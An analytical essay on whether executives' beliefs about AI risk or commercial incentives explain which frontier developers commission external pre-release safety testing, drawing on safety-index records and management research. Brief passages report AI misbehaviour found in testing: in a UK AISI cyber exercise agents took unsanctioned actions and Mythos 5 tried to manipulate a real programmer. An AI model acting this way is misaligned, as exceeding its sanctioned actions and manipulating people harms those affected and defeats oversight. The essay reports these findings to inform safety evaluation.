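# Do leaders' beliefs about AI risk explain which frontier developers use outside safety testing?

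## What outside testing before release is, and which developers use it

Outside testing before release, also called external pre-deployment testing, is the safety evaluation of an AI model by people who do not work for its developer, before the model is released to the public. Testers look for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a network, and dangerous tendencies, such as deceiving the people in charge of the model. They also test whether the model's safeguards withstand attack. The developers considered here train the most capable general-purpose models. They are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta (Llama and Muse Spark), Elon Musk's xAI (Grok), the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, and the French company Mistral.

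Some of these companies bring in several teams of testers for a major model, and others report none at all. On the beliefs account, the difference comes mainly from what founders and executives think about serious risk from AI. On the incentives account, it comes mainly from what each company stands to gain or lose, whatever its leaders think. A company may want to head off a rule, work with a government, satisfy customers, or avoid delay. People use "external testing" for at least four different activities, so it helps to define the term strictly before weighing the two accounts.

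### Four activities under one name

A commissioned evaluator is a private or non-profit body that a developer invites or pays to test a model. Apollo Research studies deception and scheming (a model's covert pursuit of aims its developers did not choose), Irregular studies hacking ability, SecureBio studies biology, and METR studies how far models can work on their own, including on AI research. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one such job in unusual detail. SecureBio got access to OpenAI's new flagship model on 26 October 2026, sent preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated launch candidates on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. OpenAI supplied several variants of the model, including one with no biological safeguards. Another variant, with only the filters around the model switched off,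 rarely refused requests on a benchmark about evading screening, although earlier OpenAI models had refused under the same condition. Variants with the full production safeguards did refuse, so ordinary users would probably never have encountered the flaw, but OpenAI responded to SecureBio's finding by sending a variant that refused every request.

Government testing bodies do much the same work. The two main ones are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US centre CAISI, which appears under its new name, CAISSI, in reports from November 2026. OpenAI reported no financial ties to either body in its survey answers for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. OpenAI also reported giving UK AISI non-public material, such as prototypes of its safeguards and the design of its monitoring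 system.

These bodies still need developers to give them access. Anthropic chose to launch Mythos 5.1, a version of its strongest model for approved partners only, on 1 September 2026 without giving UK AISI access first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cites the Financial Times. Similar US organisations did get access, and this was the first time UK AISI had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. The restricted launch does not explain the change, since UK AISI had been allowed to test Mythos 5, which was equally restricted. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* leaves the reason open. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* points out that withholding one model may be a single decision rather than a policy.

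In an independent review, an outsider checks the developer's own evaluations, including whether the figures are right, the tests were hard enough and the conclusions follow. The reviewer may never test the model directly. The Future of Life Institute tracks independent review separately from outside testing, and in July 2026 it entered "Not Mentioned" for all nine companies, including those with long lists of testers. An Illinois law will require large developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028, though that auditor will check whether the developer complied with its own safety framework.

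Anyone can do a weaker kind of review by reading a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its evaluations and safeguards. For Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, researchers compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards, and with cards from OpenAI and Google, to judge how transparent and verifiable the reporting was. They did not test the models. Such reviewers can check only what developers publish, and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) argues that developers should publish more, because the science of evaluation is young and testers sometimes work under severe time pressure before a release.

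Some outside testing happens after release. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, UK AISI ran 122 evaluation attempts with seven models on two imitation company networks, and its investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the attempts. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Mythos 5, with its safety filters off, tried to manipulate a real programmer. Developers can also offer bug bounties. From April to June 2026, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, which it had already released. The jailbreak had to be a single method of getting past the safeguards on all five of OpenAI's biology questions. Testing after release can lead to repairs, but it comes too late to inform the decision to release. For an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, it may also come too late for repairs,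 because nobody can recall the copies.

Only the work of commissioned evaluators and government bodies, done before release, counts as outside testing from here on.

### What varies from one test to the next

Testing time is the easiest thing to compare. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of serious risk. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen's compilation of information from system cards and testers' reports, suggests that actual windows are usually shorter. An AI model drafted the compilation and miclchen spot-checked it. METR had three weeks with GPT-5 in the summer of 2025. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic launched on 5 February 2026, UK AISI had three working days and CAISI had a one-week window. Apollo Research received its first copy of that model twelve days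 before the launch and declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5. Its work on GPT-6.2 Astra ran over fifteen weekdays from first access to final report, which is long by recent standards but a week short of the code's figure.

Some testers complained to Axios in July 2026 that they now get days to test a model, where they used to get weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Researchers also often share a single connection to the model, with a cap on use, and reach the cap before they can finish a large evaluation.

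Depth of access matters at least as much. The Future of Life Institute's survey ranks it in five levels, from shallowest to deepest: using the same interface as a customer, filters included; using the model with its filters off; using a "helpful-only" version, without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests; retraining the model; and directly accessing its internal workings. OpenAI and Meta reported giving at least one tester the helpful-only version. Google DeepMind reported giving access with the relevant filters off. No company reported giving deeper access than the helpful-only version. Anthropic left the question blank, although its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 describes giving UK AISI the model's full chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers.

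Outside testing is of limited use to anyone but the developer if testers cannot publish, and developers differ in what they allow. OpenAI lets testers write freely about a model after its release, but a non-disclosure agreement covers pre-release results, which need OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI has the final say over what goes in the system card. METR published on those terms and stated that OpenAI's review had not altered its conclusions. Anthropic lets testers publish after it reviews the text and possibly redacts parts of it. Google DeepMind writes its own high-level summary. Some evaluators, including government bodies, prefer to keep their full findings private, however, according to OpenAI's response to the survey.

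OpenAI offers to pay all its outside testers, though some decline. It lists METR and the two government bodies as having no financial ties to it. Google DeepMind pays testers for their time. Both companies say payment never depends on the findings. Anthropic and Meta did not specify their arrangements. Access may be a bigger concern than payment, because even an unpaid tester needs the developer's permission to test again. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that "you have to stay on their good side." Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, also notes open questions about the field's independence, even as Anthropic and OpenAI expand their use of outside testing.

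Outside testing "before release" can finish before or after a model is in broad use inside the company. OpenAI reported in the survey that outside tests of GPT-5.5 finished after broad internal use had begun, while Meta reported that its outside tests finished before that stage. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that public release is no longer the threshold that matters, because a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests. If he is right, a test can meet the definition used here and still come after the model could have done harm.

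### The record

The best single record comes from two editions of the Future of Life Institute's index. The December 2025 edition covered one leading model from each of eight companies. The July 2026 edition did the same for nine companies, using public documents up to 3 June and a survey that five of them answered. The last column of the table adds newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI. For the other seven companies, the table stops at the July edition.

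| Developer | December 2025 edition | July 2026 edition | Newer models, to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5: UK AISI, Apollo Research | Claude Opus 4.7: UK AISI | METR (Mythos 5, Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.2); UK AISI (Opus 5) |
| OpenAI | GPT-5: nine testers, including METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, CAISI and UK AISI | GPT-5.5: Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, CAISI, UK AISI and others | UK AISI, Apollo Research, Gray Swan, SecureBio (GPT-6 Astra); SecureBio (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
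| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro: outside testers, unnamed | Gemini 3.1 Pro: Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | – |
| Meta | Llama 4: not mentioned | Muse Spark: Scale AI, Handshake AI, Apollo Research, Irregular, and four firms on biosecurity | – |
| xAI | Grok 4: outside testers, unnamed (survey answer) | Grok 4.1: not specified in the system card | – |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.6: a Chinese state academy, CAICT (survey answer) | GLM-5: none commissioned (survey answer) | – |
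| DeepSeek | R1: not mentioned | V4: no public mention | – |
| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen3-Max: not mentioned | Qwen 3.5 Max: no public mention | – |
| Mistral | Not in this edition | Mistral Large 3: no public mention | – |

The newer entries show both leading companies still using outside testing, though the testers change. For Mythos 5, in June 2026, Anthropic cited METR's tests as consistent with its own view that the model remained well below its engineers at AI research. Anthropic reported tests by UK AISI on simulated networks for Opus 5 in July, and cited METR again for Fable 5.1 in September. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Version 5.2 of both came out on 9 November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz,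 2026), a commentary on the system card, lists a METR report on the model's capabilities among its contents.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) has sections on alignment tests by UK AISI and Apollo Research, and on UK AISI's check of whether overseers can follow the model's reasoning. OpenAI also worked with Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems, to test prompt injection, in which hostile text in a web page or file hijacks the model. SecureBio assessed GPT-6 Astra before release and also assessed its successor.

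### Disclosure and conduct

The table shows what companies have disclosed, which can change even when their testing doesn't. Google DeepMind used outside testers for Gemini 2.5 Pro but would not name them, and by July it had named three. The count of named testers rose from zero to three, though the testing itself may not have changed. xAI reported in the 2025 survey that outsiders had tested Grok 4, but it did not return the 2026 survey, and its entry changed to "not specified". That change doesn't show whether xAI stopped using outside testers. Among the July entries without testers, only Z.ai's is an outright denial.

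Much of the detail also comes from the companies themselves. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. OpenAI's entries are better supported than most because METR and SecureBio have published their own accounts of the work. A company that fills in the survey also tends to look better than an equally careful one that does not.

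A longer list of outside testers is not necessarily better. Meta lists eight organisations, but it describes four of them (Deloitte, Faculty AI, SecureBio and Frontier Design) as helping with threat modelling, experiment design and the interpretation of results, so they may not all have tested the model. Microsoft's red team was one of GPT-5's nine testers, and miclchen notes that Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor. The team fits the definition because its members do not work for OpenAI, but few people would call them disinterested.

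Z.ai's change of answer is harder to interpret. In 2025 the company said that CAICT, an academy under China's industry ministry, had evaluated GLM-4.6 for "general safety issues". In 2026 it said it had commissioned no external testing. Z.ai may have stopped using outside testers, but the 2026 question is about testing by organisations with no financial or governance ties to the company, for the dangerous capabilities that the company itself treats as priorities. A general safety check by a state academy might not qualify, so Z.ai could have answered "no" without changing its practice. It is also unclear which model the answer concerns, because the survey form still lists GLM-4.6 while the institute files the reply under GLM-5.

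There is strong evidence that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each used outside testers on a major model in 2026. The evidence about the other five companies is much weaker. Z.ai probably did no testing of the kind the survey asked about, and xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have not said whether they used outside testers. Their silence is some evidence that they did not, since a company that had paid for outside tests would usually have reason to mention them, but it is far from proof. Such silence should become rarer under US state laws that require large developers to summarise the role of third-party evaluators.

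### A rule for the decision to test

To see where the two accounts disagree, it helps to write the choice down as a sum. The rule below is a device for sorting arguments. It comes from no developer and no study, and real executives do not decide with a formula. A developer invites outside testers if

p × q × L + R > C

where

- p is the chance, as the leaders perceive it, that the model has a serious hazard their own staff have missed;
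- q is the chance that outside testers would find that hazard in time;
- L is the loss that finding it would avoid, as the leaders value it;
- R is the reward that others give for testing, such as goodwill from regulators, government contracts or customers' trust;
- C is the cost, including fees, staff time, delay and the danger of leaks.

In an invented example, a company's leaders put L at $2 billion, q at one in four, and p, the chance of a hidden hazard, at 1%. Testing would cost $10 million, mostly through delay, and would earn goodwill worth $4 million. Then p × q × L is 0.01 × 0.25 × $2,000 million, or $5 million. Adding the goodwill brings the total to $9 million, which is less than the cost, so the company releases the model untested. If a new chief executive puts p at 2%, the first term doubles to $10 million, the total rises to $14 million, and the company uses outside testers.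 The decision changes at a p of 1.2%, so a modest difference of opinion is enough to change it.

In the second case, the old chief executive is still in charge and the 1% is unchanged, but a government department announces that it prefers to buy models that outsiders have tested. This raises R from $4 million to $7 million. The total is now $12 million, more than the $10 million cost, so the company tests, even though nobody there has changed their mind about the danger. In both cases, an outside observer sees only that a company that did not test now does.

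The beliefs account attributes the differences between developers to p and L. Leaders who expect catastrophe put p higher, and leaders who count harm to strangers as well as harm to the company put L higher, so L depends on values as much as on forecasts. The incentives account attributes the differences to R and C. The lawsuits and fines that a good testing record might avert are losses too, but counting them under R keeps the two accounts separate, because courts and regulators impose them whatever the leaders believe. C can change for reasons unrelated to competition, such as the damage a test itself can do. eWeek reports that Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations after UK AISI's July exercise and other failures of containment.

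The remaining term, q, belongs to neither account, and the developer partly controls it. A test that lasts three working days over a capped connection has a lower q than one that lasts three weeks with a helpful-only model, and it also costs less. A company that tests mainly for R has little reason to pay for the longer test if the reward comes from being able to announce one, whereas a company that fears a hidden hazard wants the testers to find it. The length and depth of a test may therefore reveal more about motive than the number of testers named in a system card. This inference is loose, though, because a worried company in a close race also faces a high C and may cut its tests short, and a government or customer that reads the results closely can give a company other reasons to test in depth.

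## The view that leaders' beliefs decide

The head of an AI company who thinks there is a real chance that one of its models will help somebody start an epidemic, or escape its developers' control, wants to hear about problems early, even if that delays a launch. Such a leader is more willing to give a tester another week. The same leader has reason to hire safety staff who share the worry, and who know the evaluators, negotiate access to the model and argue for tests while the chief executive is busy with other things. These staff write testing into the company's release policy, so that skipping a test requires a decision and an explanation. They also sign standing contracts with evaluators, which make later tests easier to arrange because the lawyers have already settled confidentiality and the engineers have already set up access.

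A leader who thinks the danger is imaginary sees only drawbacks in the same proposal. In the decision rule above, this leader's p is close to zero, so only an outside reward can justify a test. If the company then settles for a shallow test, its employees probably won't object, because it never hired people who would.

The beliefs account is attractive because it explains how a difference of opinion between two leaders can become a lasting difference between their companies. Once the staff, policy and contracts are in place, testing can continue even if the leader is distracted, and perhaps for a while under a new leader.

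A leader who fears AI will use outside testing only if they also believe that outsiders could find something the company's own staff would miss, and that the delay won't give the lead to a more careless rival. Someone can expect catastrophe and conclude that the safest course is to build the technology first. The view should therefore be tested as a claim about all three beliefs together, which makes it hard to refute. Whenever a fearful leader doesn't use outside testing, a defender can reply that the leader lacked one of the other beliefs. That reply is fair only if there is some evidence for it apart from the lack of testing.

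### Why founders could matter more here

In most large companies, a chief executive with unusual opinions needs the approval of a board to act on them, and the board answers to shareholders. Meta and xAI are exceptions. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, owns roughly an eighth of the company but holds about three-fifths of the votes, because each of his special shares carries ten votes and each ordinary share carries one. He can therefore outvote all the other shareholders and replace the directors. Musk founded xAI in 2023 and ran it as a private company. His rocket company, SpaceX, bought it in February 2026, but he stayed in charge because he also runs SpaceX and controls most of its votes.

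Voting control lets a founder overrule investors on how much to spend on caution, so it can lead to more testing than investors want if the founder is worried about AI risk, or less if not.

SecureBio delivered its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra four days before the release, which left little time for a long committee process. The response to a late finding is therefore likely to depend on a handful of executives and how seriously they take it.

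Outside rules are also weaker than those in aviation or medicine, where a company cannot sell a product until a regulator approves it. A developer can comply with a disclosure rule like those in the US state laws mentioned above by reporting that it used no outside evaluators. Where the law leaves the choice to the developer, on the beliefs account, the decision-maker's view of the danger determines whether the developer uses outside testing.

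### Research on executives

The general idea is much older than the AI companies. Hambrick and Mason (1984), in *Upper Echelons*, proposed that top managers' backgrounds partly predict a company's strategy and performance. The reasoning is that executives face more information than they can absorb, so they have to interpret it. *Upper Echelons Theory*, a reference entry on the idea, describes executives as viewing their situations through "their own highly personalized lenses", which differ with experience, values and personality. Two executives could therefore interpret the same alarming test result differently.

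Other scholars thought this greatly overstated executives' influence, since habit, industry custom and competition leave them little room to choose. To reconcile the two views, Donald Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein argued in 1987 that executives matter in proportion to their managerial discretion, meaning the range of options they have. A founder with a majority of the votes, plenty of cash and few legal constraints has a lot of discretion. *Managerial Style and Attention*, a more recent theory paper by Dessein and Santos, also supports the view that individual executives matter. It shows that in complex environments small differences in managers' expertise can produce very different firms, because managers focus their limited attention on what they already know, so a chief executive who has thought about biosecurity for years will notice a biosecurity problem.

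Evidence is harder to get than theory, because a company and its chief executive usually come as a pair. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, got round this by following managers who changed employers. From records covering 1969 to 1999, they assembled about 600 firms and slightly over 500 top managers who had each spent at least three years at two or more of the firms. They then broke each firm's policy in each year into parts:

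policy = firm effect + year effect + the firm's circumstances that year + manager effect + unexplained remainder

The manager effect is what a manager seems to carry from one firm to the next. Adding these effects raised the share of variation that the model explained by more than four percentage points on average, with a gain of about 11 points for the number of acquisitions and only two for debt. Individual managers could differ a lot. Firms in the sample averaged about 0.7 acquisitions a year, and a manager at the upper quartile added 0.44 to that, while one at the lower quartile subtracted 0.49.

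Bertrand and Schoar also checked the timing. When they repeated the analysis as if each manager had joined the second firm three years early, most of the link between the manager's record at the first firm and policy at the second disappeared. So the changes generally came after the manager arrived, but this doesn't prove that the manager caused them. A board that has already decided to buy many companies may hire a manager who likes acquisitions, and Bertrand and Schoar say that they were not estimating a causal effect.

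Chin, Hambrick and Treviño (2013), in *Political Ideologies of CEOs*, studied something closer to belief than style in general. They coded the political donations that 249 chief executives made in the ten years before they got the job, which excludes donations made in office to suit the employer's interests. They compared these politics with the firms' records on corporate social responsibility, meaning what a firm does for workers, communities or the environment beyond what the law requires. Liberal chief executives advanced social responsibility more than conservative ones, and the link was stronger when the chief executive had more power.

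Conservative chief executives in the study cut back on social responsibility when their firms were doing poorly, while liberal ones largely maintained it. The researchers call the conservatives "fair weather supporters" in a passage reproduced in Business and Management INK's *Left, Right and CSR* (2013). If safety testing works the same way, the influence of a leader's beliefs will be clearest when testing has become inconvenient.

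*Are Red or Blue Companies More Likely to go Green?* (Di Giuli and Kostovetsky, 2012) estimates the effect of a leader's politics using the 3,000 largest listed US companies from 2003 to 2009. Firms whose chief executive had donated only to Democrats scored 0.154 standard deviations higher on social responsibility than firms whose chief executive had donated only to Republicans, after allowing for industry, home state and other features of the firm and the executive. If the scores followed a bell curve, this would move a firm from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. That difference is too small to reliably guess a chief executive's politics from the firm's score.

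The link between CEOs' politics and corporate social responsibility seems solid. *CEO Characteristics and Corporate Social Responsibility and Irresponsibility* (Ozgen, Sim and colleagues, 2026) pooled 420 studies and found that liberalism was one of only three CEO traits associated with both more responsible and less irresponsible conduct.

Di Giuli and Kostovetsky also combined the politics of the chief executive, directors, founders and home state into one measure. Its link with social responsibility was strongest in medium-sized firms and not statistically significant in the very largest. They suggest that personal preferences "break the tie" when the financial costs and benefits are close, as they were in the invented example above. Google and Meta are among the largest companies in the world, so this evidence counts against the beliefs account. Leaders' beliefs could still matter there,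 though, because the costs and benefits of a particular test can be close even at a very large company.

Employees' beliefs may also matter. Gupta, Briscoe and Hambrick (2017), in *Red, blue, and purple firms*, used donations to measure the politics of employees at Fortune 500 companies, and found that employees' politics also predicted advances in social responsibility. The effect appeared stronger in firms that depend heavily on skilled staff. AI developers are such firms, and a researcher who leaves over safety can quickly find work at a competitor. A leader who seems to choose outside testing out of conviction may therefore be acting partly to keep the research team.

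### Leaders who left by accident

Most of this research has trouble separating a chief executive's influence from the board's, since boards often choose a new chief executive because they want a new policy. When the policy then changes, the new leader gets credit for a decision the board had already made. Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, separated the two by studying departures unrelated to the firm's situation. Small (2011), in *Managers Who Lack Style*, published the researchers' own summary of an earlier version, which covered 8,615 firms from 1990 to 2007 and used deaths, health problems and, in some parts, natural retirements.

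Fee and his co-authors found no significant abnormal change in growth, investment, debt or profitability after departures that did not reflect the firm's situation. If leaders impose their own styles, policy should change more than usual after such departures. Changes were unusually large after departures that did reflect the firm's situation, and larger where the board could probably choose from more candidates. The researchers interpret this to mean that leaders can have real styles, but that boards know what those styles are and pick the one they want. Bertrand and Schoar had reported that managers carry a style from one employer to the next, but Fee and his co-authors found no sign of this.

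In *Revisiting managerial “style”*, Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023) repeated the 2003 study and mostly got weaker results. They then assigned managers at random to firms where the managers had never worked, and these fake careers "explained" company policy about as well as the real ones. Apparently, a model with hundreds of manager terms can fit noise. This should also lower confidence in later work that uses similar methods, such as Cai, Liu and Zhang's *Is ESG a Managerial Style?*, which attributes a substantial part of firms' environmental, social and governance results to chief executives' innate characteristics.

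Defenders of executive influence have two decent replies. The first is that averages can hide large differences between firms. In *Good and Bad CEOs*, Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2023) studied 449 deaths of chief executives at listed US firms between 1980 and 2012, of which 152 were sudden. Like Fee and his co-authors, they found no significant change in average operating performance. But after sudden deaths the changes varied unusually widely, with some firms improving and others getting worse. Share prices also varied widely, falling by at least 13% over four days in a tenth of cases and rising by at least 11% in another tenth. The variation in later performance was especially wide after founders died. Jenter and colleagues found no such variation in performance after deaths that followed an illness, and they point out that Fee's team had not separated these from sudden deaths.

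The other reply comes from research on managerial discretion. Wernicke, Sajko and Boone (2022) argue in *How much influence do CEOs have on company actions and outcomes?* that a leader's influence is easier to see in social responsibility, which a firm has to decide on, than in profits, which depend on much else, including luck. This answers Fee's finding on profitability better than it answers the findings on debt and investment, which are also deliberate decisions. In the paper's main sample of 1,199 chief executives at 819 US firms, the identity of the chief executive accounted for 29.8% of the variation in social responsibility scores. The figure was still 26.9% when the researchers extended Fee's data on departures and repeated the analysis on 359 changes of leader caused by death, ill health or natural retirement. The chief executive's share was also higher in industries that give managers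 more discretion (32.7%) than in those that give them less (27.0%).

The result on unplanned departures is the best answer to Fee in this literature, but the headline number depends heavily on the method. Wernicke and colleagues compare each chief executive with the firm's condition just before the appointment. If a firm scores 5 under one leader, 10 under the next and 12 under a third, the middle leader made a difference of 5 compared with the predecessor, but only 1 compared with the firm's average of 9, the baseline in older methods. When Wernicke and colleagues applied other methods to the same ratings, the share credited to chief executives was 22.3%, 12.7% and, with Bertrand and Schoar's approach, 6.8%. The 6.8% figure is based on only 48 executives who had led more than one firm.

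A more serious problem with the 30% figure is that the method attributes to a chief executive almost anything that changed at the firm during their tenure, after adjusting for the year, the industry and the firm's prior condition. If a lawsuit or a demanding new customer pushed the firm into better behaviour in those years, the improvement counts as the chief executive's. Studying accidental departures doesn't fix this, because lawsuits and new customers can arrive after an accident too. A large share for chief executives is therefore compatible with their beliefs having had a much smaller effect.

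The evidence for discretion is mixed. A gap of 5.7 percentage points between industries is in the direction Hambrick and Finkelstein would expect, but it is modest. Wernicke and colleagues expect chief executives to matter less under heavy regulation, but they did not test this, because they left highly regulated industries out of their sample. *Strategic leaders and corporate social responsibility*, a meta-analysis of 318 samples by UNLV's Gonzalo Molina Sieiro and colleagues, found that how much freedom a country gives managers made only a limited difference. It also linked social responsibility more strongly to the characteristics of boards than of executives. This distinction matters less at a company like Meta, because the founder can choose the board.

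This evidence supports a moderate version of the beliefs account. Leaders probably influence voluntary policies, and founders probably more than most, but the effect could be small. Social responsibility is an imperfect stand-in for outside testing. Both are voluntary, and a chief executive can order either, but an outside test, unlike a charity programme, might produce a finding that stops the main product from shipping. The pressures against outside testing are therefore likely to be stronger, and a leader would need more conviction to overcome them.

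### What should be true if beliefs decide

If leaders' beliefs decide, companies whose leaders talk publicly about catastrophe should invite outside testers more often, and give them more time and deeper access, than companies whose leaders dismiss the risk. The match need not be perfect, since what leaders say in public may differ from what they think. But with only nine developers, one clear exception matters a lot, and Musk is an obvious candidate because he has warned about AI for years while his company has one of the weaker records on outside testing. A good match would support the view only weakly, since a company that markets itself on safety has commercial reasons both to sound worried and to test.

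A more demanding prediction is that a change of leader should change testing even if the incentives stay the same. This is hard to check because, according to Fee's work, companies rarely change leaders at random, and whatever made them want a new leader may also have changed the rewards for testing. The effect may also take a while to show if the old safety staff and contracts are still in place. The change must also involve the leader who makes the decisions. Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic of AI catastrophe, left Meta at the end of 2025, but Zuckerberg stayed. When a founder with a majority of the votes replaces a lieutenant, the new person's opinions may matter less than the founder's reasons for the appointment. The clearest test would be a founder who changed their mind about the danger in a year with no new law, lawsuit or large customer that could explain a change in testing.

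Finally, developers under equal pressure should respond differently. When a competitor releases a strong model early, other developers have a reason to hurry. If convictions work in AI as they did among the chief executives in Chin and colleagues' study, worried leaders will keep a three-week test in the schedule, while leaders who support testing only when it is convenient will cut it to three days or drop it. Likewise, when a new rule binds several companies on the same date, some should do the minimum and others much more. Equal pressure is rare, because a company funded by advertising has different customers to please from one that sells to banks and hospitals. But if companies whose leaders hold very different beliefs all start testing within months of the same rule, and to about the same depth, those beliefs probably explain little about who tests.

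## The view that incentives decide

On the incentives account, most people in the same job would respond to the same pressures in much the same way, so replacing the chief executive wouldn't change much. Leaders don't have to be cynics for this to be true. An executive who thinks AI catastrophe is science fiction can still have good reasons to pay for outside tests. Legislators may be drafting a law, a defence ministry may be choosing a supplier, or a big customer may want paperwork to show its own regulator. If a rival is about to launch, even an executive who is very worried about AI can have good reasons to skip the tests.

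### Testing to head off a law

Companies sometimes regulate themselves to prevent outside regulation. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) modelled how far they should go. Polluting firms first choose how much to clean up voluntarily. Consumers who dislike the pollution then decide whether to push for a law, which is expensive because they have to organise and lobby. The firms foresee this, so they clean up just enough that pushing for a law is not worth the expense. They deter lobbying by treating consumers better, whereas a company usually deters a competitor by making its market less attractive to enter.

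Invented figures show how this would work for AI. Suppose a law requiring deep outside tests would be worth $100 million to the public, and a campaign certain to win it would cost $30 million. If developers do no testing, the public gains $70 million overall by campaigning. If they voluntarily do testing that the public values at $70 million, the law would add only $30 million, so the public would gain nothing overall by campaigning and the developers would have no reason to offer more. After an accident, when people are angry and easy to organise, the campaign might cost only $10 million, and the developers would have to offer $90 million worth of testing to prevent it. If the campaign cost more than $100 million, they could do no testing and still not face one.

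Voluntary testing should therefore increase as a law becomes easier to pass, but remain below what the law would have required. Maxwell and his co-authors checked the first prediction against data on toxic chemical releases, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. Firms cut their releases when the threat grew. But a firm's managers may share the views of the conservationists around them, in which case some of the effect comes from the managers' beliefs.

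Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, avoided this problem by running experiments on the people who might ask for a law. Fairly modest voluntary programmes made voters, activists and government officials less keen on strict environmental rules. This is good evidence that pre-emption can work, though it doesn't show how often companies intend it. Egorov and Harstad (2017) give a theoretical reason to expect pre-emption. In their model, firms facing an active regulator regulate themselves to pre-empt public rules, and the possibility of self-regulation also causes delays.

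The effect in the experiments was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. This is hard for AI developers to achieve, because a law would bind all of them and each would prefer the others to do the testing that prevents it. The biggest companies have the most to lose from a strict law, and their conduct most affects opinion of the industry. So if developers test mainly to pre-empt a law, we would expect large, famous developers to do most of the testing and small ones to rely on them.

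The threat also has to be credible. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported in September that the White House wanted the industry to find ways to police itself, and that most people expected no swift action from Washington. A weak threat should lead to little testing. But nobody had settled which evaluators the government would trust, and some officials and AI executives thought the existing ones were too close to the leading companies. A developer that already works with outside testers has a better chance of influencing that choice, so it may have reason to test even when no law is expected soon.

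### The chemical industry's voluntary programme

A company that wants to prevent a law needs to look safe, and this can cost less than being safe. In 1989 the trade association of the US chemical industry launched a programme called Responsible Care. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's codes, which contained over 100 management practices. But the codes didn't specify how much pollution a company had to cut, and companies graded their own progress.

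*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined whether members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, did any better than other chemical companies. It used emissions reports from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Large and well-known companies were more likely to belong, and so were companies that polluted more than expected. Members then improved more slowly than non-members.

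The finding that members improved more slowly is uncertain. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with its own record over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, partly because few firms joined or left during the period. They are more confident that membership didn't speed up improvement. The association had never expelled a member for breaking the codes, and King and Lenox suggest that membership made firms look alike, which made the worst performers harder to identify.

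In 2005 the programme began to require certification by outsiders. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) found that this had no discernible effect on emissions across 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, found no statistically significant effect on accidents. The programme itself may still have done some good, since members seem to have had fewer accidents than comparable companies even before certification.

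King and Lenox contrast this with nuclear power, where the industry's own safety body has twice given the government regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. They suspect that self-regulation needs penalties imposed by outsiders who know enough to judge each company.

The chemical evidence mainly undermines the inference that an AI company must care about safety if it signs up for outside scrutiny. It is less informative about whether the scrutiny is useful, because a certifier checks a management system, whereas SecureBio's testers told OpenAI about a problem with its model that could be fixed before release. The closest parallel to Responsible Care in AI is a brief test with shallow access that mainly results in a line in a system card.

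### What a government can offer

Governments can also reward testing directly, for example with expertise that a developer can't easily hire. Much of what experts know about nuclear weapons and some biological weapons is classified, so a company's own staff may be unable to judge whether a model's answer is dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced models, says outside assessors may be particularly helpful in specialised and classified areas.

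This help can be substantial. According to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), UK AISI began trying to break OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and met with the company about once a week. Each time UK AISI found weaknesses, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and UK AISI tried again. OpenAI apparently got months of skilled testing for little more than the cost of its own staff's time.

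Outside testing also lets a developer learn about problems early, from somebody with a reason to be discreet. If an official finds a flaw during a joint test, the company can fix it before a journalist or a criminal finds it. And officials who have worked with a company for a year are likely to consult the company before they write a rule that affects it.

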